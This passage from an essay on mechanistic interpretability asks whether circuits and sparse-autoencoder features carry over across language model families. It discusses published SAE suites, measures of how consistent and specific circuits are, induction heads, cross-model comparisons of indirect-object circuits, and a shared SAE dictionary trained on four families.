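Even these bounds are too optimistic for real models, which are far from a random sample. Trott points out that the available models exist because of particular research and commercial interests. Developers also copy each other's architectures, train on overlapping web text, and sometimes train one company's model on the output of another's, as DeepSeek did when it trained Llama models on its own model's output. If ten families are so closely related that they amount to three independent ones, the bound falls from 74% to 37%. Publication can add further bias, since a circuit that appears in every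 model makes a better paper than one that appears in only some.

The population of models also changes. Qwen3.5-2B, released in 2026, uses linear attention in three of every four blocks. A bound based on older designs doesn't cover a model like this, no matter how many older designs researchers have tested.

One could reply that sampling is the wrong approach when a few families account for most of the models people use, and that researchers could examine each important model instead. In a 2020 passage that Trott quotes, Olah and others wrote that if circuits mostly differ between models, the field would have to concentrate on a few socially important models "and hope they stop changing every year".

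### How published SAEs steer the choice of models

Studying SAE features in a new model family takes a lot of compute and storage if nobody has trained SAEs for it. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides SAEs for every layer of Gemma 3 in five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, for both the base and instruction-tuned models. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, also titled *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), this required storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters. The company describes the suite as, to its knowledge, the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab.

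Few university groups could produce a similar suite of sparse autoencoders for another model family, and researchers who choose Gemma get one for free. The main alternatives cover Llama and Qwen. The table follows a comparison in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which introduces the last suite listed.

| Suite | Models covered | Text used to train the SAEs |
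|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 | Proprietary |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 | Proprietary |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | SlimPajama, a public collection |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | Proprietary |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Instruction-tuned Qwen3 | FineWeb-Edu, a public collection |

*Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides SAEs for seven models, including some mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the network processes each token. This makes Qwen a third family with a good supply of SAEs, and researchers have begun to use them. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), for example, uses published SAEs for Gemma, Qwen and Llama to study what determines the language of a model's answer.

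The available SAEs also affect which parts of a model researchers study. For each Gemma 3 model, SAEs with a million features exist only for the residual stream at four layers. Gemma Scope 2 also includes SAEs trained with extra random seeds, which lets researchers test directly whether features reappear across seeds, but only at those four layers and for one combination of width and sparsity.

Differences between suites can also look like differences between families, as may have happened with the emotion features in Llama and Gemma. Qwen-Scope adds another such difference. Delisle and Tan note that it filters out very large activations without specifying the threshold. The suite would have its own effect in the equation above, which is hard to separate from the family effect when each family has a different suite.

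Circuits made of whole attention heads don't need SAEs, so testing them in many families takes much less compute. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and evaluating circuits, applies one algorithm to models from six families on two tasks. Each search took between 86 and 366 seconds. Compute therefore partly explains the lack of cross-family evidence for SAE features, but it is a much weaker reason for not testing circuits of heads across families.

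### Does one model have one circuit for a task?

Comparing circuits between models assumes that each model has a definite circuit. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested this assumption on six tasks and five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They asked whether a circuit is consistent (the same parts matter from one example to the next) and specific (it matters more for its own task than for others).

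For each of 1,000 examples per task, an automated method estimated how much each part of the model contributed to the answer. A part belongs to the task's circuit if it ranked in the top 10% in at least half of the examples. Consistency is the average share of an example's top 10% of parts that belong to the task's circuit.

To measure specificity, they removed the circuit and recorded how much accuracy fell on its own task. They then subtracted the average fall on that task when each of the other five circuits was removed instead. If removing the addition circuit lowered addition accuracy by 40 points and removing the other circuits lowered it by 38 on average, the difference, or specificity gap, would be only 2 points.

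The table shows results for large components (attention heads and MLP blocks) and for single neurons inside the MLP blocks. An MLP block is the part of a layer that processes each token separately. EAP-IG and RelP are methods for estimating contributions.

| Parts of the circuit | Median consistency, EAP-IG | Median consistency, RelP | Specificity gap, EAP-IG | Specificity gap, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
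| Heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 78.4% | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Single neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of large components are consistent but barely specific to a task, while circuits of neurons are specific but barely consistent. Neither kind gives a stable description of how the model performs a particular task.

Some of the overlap between component circuits is unavoidable. Gemma 2 2B has 234 large components, of which 26 are MLP blocks, and MLP blocks make up at least 93.5% of the Gemma circuits that EAP-IG finds. A circuit of 20 components would therefore include about 19 MLP blocks. Any two sets of 19 blocks chosen from 26 must share at least 12, even if the tasks have nothing in common.

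The result also depends heavily on the method. For the same task in the same model, the EAP-IG and RelP component circuits had an average overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical circuits. The EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. If one study used EAP-IG on Gemma and another used RelP on Llama, their circuits would probably differ greatly even if the models worked identically.

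Li and Subramani repeated the analysis with SAE features, but only in Gemma 2 2B, for which Gemma Scope was available. The feature circuits were about as specific as the neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent. Using features therefore did not solve the problem in this model, and one model is not enough to tell whether it would in others.

Even a single task may be too broad for one circuit to explain. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits for variants of the same task, such as puzzles with different numbers of people or different sentence structures. A circuit found on one variant often failed to explain the model's behaviour on another. Before calling two models' circuits different, researchers should check how much the circuit varies within each model.

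### The case for universality

None of this refutes universality, the hypothesis that different models learn the same features and circuits. Olah and others (2020) wrote that if the strongest form of the hypothesis is true, researchers could draw up something like a periodic table of visual features found across models. They also allowed for a middle position, in which some findings carry over and others do not.

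Induction heads are the best-supported example in language models. Suppose a text introduces Tamsin Okafor and later mentions Tamsin again. At the second "Tamsin", an induction head attends to the token that followed the first one and makes "Okafor" more likely. This depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which has already marked "Okafor" as the token after "Tamsin".

Trott reviews evidence that induction heads correspond across models along four of the five axes. Models of various sizes have heads with this function, and these heads develop along similar paths and tend to occupy similar relative depths. They also relate to previous-token heads in the same way, but this is weaker evidence than the rest because that relationship is part of the definition of an induction circuit.

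These heads are also useful for predicting the next token, since texts repeat names and phrases, so there is good reason to expect them in models nobody has examined yet. It is less clear how much they explain about larger abilities. For example, researchers still disagree about how directly the heads contribute to a model's ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt.

The Platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and others (2024) predicts that larger models trained on more data will represent the world in increasingly similar ways. Trott's results are compatible with this, because the training curves of two Pythia models of different sizes matched better when the models were larger. But similar curves for one kind of head are weak evidence for such a broad hypothesis, and other researchers dispute how much models converge.

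Tigges and others (2024) found similar algorithms in models of different sizes and at different stages of training, although the specific components varied. This supports universality of function, but those models were from the Pythia family too.

### The same task in three training pipelines

In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) compared circuits in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about a billion of its seven billion parameters at a time. One of the study's four tasks is indirect object identification, in which the model must complete a sentence such as "When Priya and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a book to" with "Priya".

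Earlier work on GPT-2 had found several kinds of head that contribute to this task. Name-mover heads attend to the name the model should produce. S-inhibition heads attend to the repeated name, here "Tom", and make it less likely. Xu found heads with these attention patterns in each model, removed them, and measured the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
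|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Name-mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

Removing the previous-token heads, the same kind of head that Trott studied, almost destroys the ability in Pythia but improves accuracy in the other two models. Heads that attend to the same place in several models can therefore have very different roles in a task.

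The controls make some of the results look less dramatic. In OLMo, removing the S-inhibition heads lowers accuracy about five times as much as removing random heads from the same layers, which lowered it by an average of 6.6 points over ten random sets. Xu describes the effect as infinitely larger because the first random set slightly improved accuracy. The fivefold difference is still good evidence that these heads matter in OLMo.

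One pair of results contradicts Xu's main claim, which is that no two of the 12 combinations of task and model have the same most important type of head with a comparable effect. On a task that requires recalling which person lives in which city, removing previous-token heads had the largest effect in both OLMo and OLMoE, with drops of 32.0 and 37.6 points. These two models share much of their training data and architecture, so this similarity would be expected if related models tend to have related circuits.

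Xu's design has the opposite weakness to Trott's, because it includes only one run of each model rather than many runs of one family. If someone retrained Pythia 1B with another seed, the previous-token heads might matter less for this task. The results refute the claim that all models solve the task with the same types of head, but they cannot show whether a given difference comes from the family or the seed. That would require several seeds of several models in several families.

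*Test, then Route* (2026) finds partial agreement across models in how they apply conditional rules given in the prompt. The step that tests the condition appears at a similar relative depth in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 8B. But in Gemma 3 4B the main steps all fall within two layers, whereas in Qwen3 8B the test of the condition peaks at layer 23 and the answer begins to emerge at layer 30. On Trott's axes, the models match in function and roughly in position, but differ in how the steps are arranged.

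Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, tried to predict a larger model's circuit from a smaller one in the same family. They learned a mapping between the two models' components on five tasks and applied it to a sixth. From Llama 3 1B to 3B, the predicted circuits averaged 0.44 on a measure of how well they preserved the model's behaviour, compared with 0.25 for a random mapping and 0.38 for circuits found directly in the larger model. Transfer was much weaker in Qwen 2.5, so how well circuits carry over between sizes can depend on the model family.

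### One dictionary for four families

Comparing SAE features between families is harder because two models' SAEs have no built-in correspondence, as *What, Where, and How* (2026) notes. Lan and others (2024) and Wang and others (2024) matched the features of separately trained SAEs by how similarly they activate on the same text. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) reports that this approach requires models with the same tokeniser and finds partners for only a minority of features. Some of the missing matches may not reflect differences between the models, since SAEs trained on a single model also learn partly different features.

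Ognev and colleagues instead trained one SAE for four base models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but they all use the same numbered list of features. Training works as follows:

1. The four models read the same text, and the method lines up the places where their different tokens end at the same point.
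2. Each encoder proposes feature activations for its own model.
3. Half of the time, the four proposals are combined to choose which features are active. The rest of the time, one randomly selected model chooses for all.
4. Each decoder has to rebuild its own model's activations, and also has to do so from the other models' feature activations.

When features were selected independently for each model, the shared SAE explained 80.3% of the variance on average, compared with 83.1% for SAEs trained separately on each model. On a typical token, each model had 128 active features, about 59 of which were active in all four models. The median correlation between a feature's activations in different models was about 0.79, 1.8 times as high as for separately trained SAEs whose features were matched afterwards.

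Many labels also applied across models. Descriptions that clearly identified a feature in at least one model averaged 0.85 out of 1 for clarity across the models, but only 17.2% of the dictionary's features had such a description.

This is probably the strongest evidence so far that SAE features can correspond across families. One objection is that the method was built to make them correspond, since training favors features in each model that can rebuild the others' activations. Ognev and colleagues reply that new models can be added after the dictionary is fixed. They trained only a new encoder and decoder for Hunyuan-1.8B, a model from another developer, and reconstruction was as good as with an SAE made for that model alone.

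The reply only partly answers the objection. The new encoder still learns from the features that the original models select, so some of the agreement comes from training. A flexible enough mapping could also find the same information in two models that organise it differently. Attaching a network with random weights as a control would show how much of the agreement comes from the text and the mapping alone.

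Evidence about function is weaker than evidence about labels. Ognev and colleagues calculated Arad and colleagues' input and output scores for the shared features, and the correlations between models averaged 0.52 for input scores and 0.48 for output scores. They conclude that the models share some functional structure but may use the same feature differently. They claim only that a shared dictionary is possible for the models they tested. Those models are all small, the training text was English, and the main results come from one relative depth.

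### "A pattern in these models" and "a universal circuit"

Trott's result could appear in a paper's abstract in any of the following forms, but the experiment supports only the first.

| Wording | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "In 36 training runs of four Pythia sizes, heads that attend strongly to the previous token appeared after about 1,000 steps." | The measurements that Trott made |
| "Pythia models develop previous-token heads after about 1,000 steps." | The same measurements in the larger Pythia models |
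| "Previous-token heads appear early in training in the Pythia, OLMo and Gemma families." | Measurements during training in each named family, preferably with several seeds |
| "Language models have a universal previous-token circuit." | A defined population of models, a test of function as well as attention, the same connections between components, and results from many families that did not simply copy one another |

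Researchers who report a pattern in a set of models should name the models they examined. If they call a circuit universal, they are also predicting what will be found in models they have not examined. They should then state which models the claim covers, which of the five axes it concerns, and what result would count against it.
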